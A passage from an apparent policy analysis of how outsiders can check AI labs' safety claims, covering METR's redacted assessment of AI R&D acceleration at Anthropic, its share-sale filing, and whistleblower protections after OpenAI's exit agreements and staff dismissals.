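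The public wording was true of Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could not tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97. Anthropic also left out the sentence about possibly exceeding two, which made the result look more reassuring. This is a mild case of selective disclosure. In Anthropic's defence, it told the public that its confidence had fallen, and it believed its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. METR also agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the models at that time was low.

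The same day, METR published a longer assessment of the situation in October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. Over 11 weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some 15 interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing power and staffing. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a common benchmark index, the estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the published measurements don't show whether the factor is above or below two.

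METR also relied on evidence it could not publish. It disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs speed up.

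That reason is plausible. Details of how a lab trains its models would interest its competitors, and a safety-minded lab may not want to speed up the race. But a company that wanted to hide an alarming result could give the same reason, and readers cannot tell which motive is behind it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions included METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

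METR had negotiated one useful protection, the right to state whether redactions had affected its findings. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and which conclusions depend on it. Redactions mattered less in some of its earlier work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies and states that, apart from the redactions it notes, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic could veto publication of a review of another part of its August report but redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

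The Gujarat experiment offers a way to judge how independent METR's assessment was.

| | Old audits in Gujarat | New audits in Gujarat | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the checker? | The plant | The researchers, at random | Anthropic invited METR |
| Who paid? | The plant | A common pool | No fee, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
| Did anyone repeat the check? | Not routinely | Yes, for a sample | No repeat with the same evidence has become public |

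METR was more independent than the plants' own auditors because Anthropic did not pay it a fee. It also published criticism of the company twice in 2026, which is some evidence that it did not soften its findings to please Anthropic. But METR acknowledges on its website that several AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and it could not do this kind of work without such access. A less outspoken group might worry that a company would not invite it back.

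Random assignment may be hard to copy, because few organisations have the expertise to assess a leading AI lab. It would be easier to have a second group, or a government body that can keep secrets, review the same redacted evidence and say whether it agrees with METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and endorses a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

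### The share-sale filing

The S-1 gave outsiders another account from the same company, written under different legal rules. Under US law, a company can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing, even by mistake, so its lawyers have a strong reason to update a statement that may have become wrong.

Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published its review, but that doesn't show that the review caused the declaration. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported the "may imminently meet" wording from the 2 November filing, three days before METR published. METR could still have influenced that wording, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's work and so had probably seen the findings before then. New internal results or the lawyers' preparations for the share sale could also explain the change.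 METR's review concerned what had happened by July, while Anthropic based its decision largely on what it expected from future models.

Such an admission may also do a company less harm in a share-sale document than in a safety report. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the company's core business plan as having AI improve AI, so some investors may take faster progress as good news. The declaration is also hard to check because, as Zinner notes, the filing does not identify the future models, quantify the acceleration Anthropic expects from them or give a date. He found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who did not read share-sale documents could easily have missed the declaration.

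### Employees as a check

An outside evaluator sees what the company agrees to show, but employees may know what it has left out. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed about 17% of the frauds at large US companies in their sample, more than auditors or the securities regulator did. Most of the whistleblowers whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

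Companies can also silence former employees. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth a great deal. The agreement also barred signatories from revealing that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees were quiet because they were satisfied or because they had signed it.

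Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely, so the signature does not prove that he knew. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

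In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Constantin writes that the company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

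Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's rules restrict how staff communicate as well as what they share. If the messages are gone, neither side may be able to prove what they contained. The 20 House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI that month asked what the three had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. A written rule that predates the chats, and records of how OpenAI had treated other staff who broke it, would make the company's account more convincing.

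Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about talking to outsiders. That would make it harder to discover omissions like the one in August, when OpenAI did not tell lawmakers about its employees' warnings.

The new legal protections cover only some of these conversations. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company with power to act, but it doesn't give them the same protection for talking to an outside research group. The European Commission's AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025, but employees will use it only if they know about it and trust it. The AI Safety Index asked companies about their whistleblowing policies, but staff may not feel safe using even a good policy.

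A committee can make it easier for employees to come forward. It can ask a lab for blank copies of its employment and exit agreements, and for written permission for current and former staff to answer the committee's questions in confidence. It can then ask a few of those staff whether the lab's reply left anything out.
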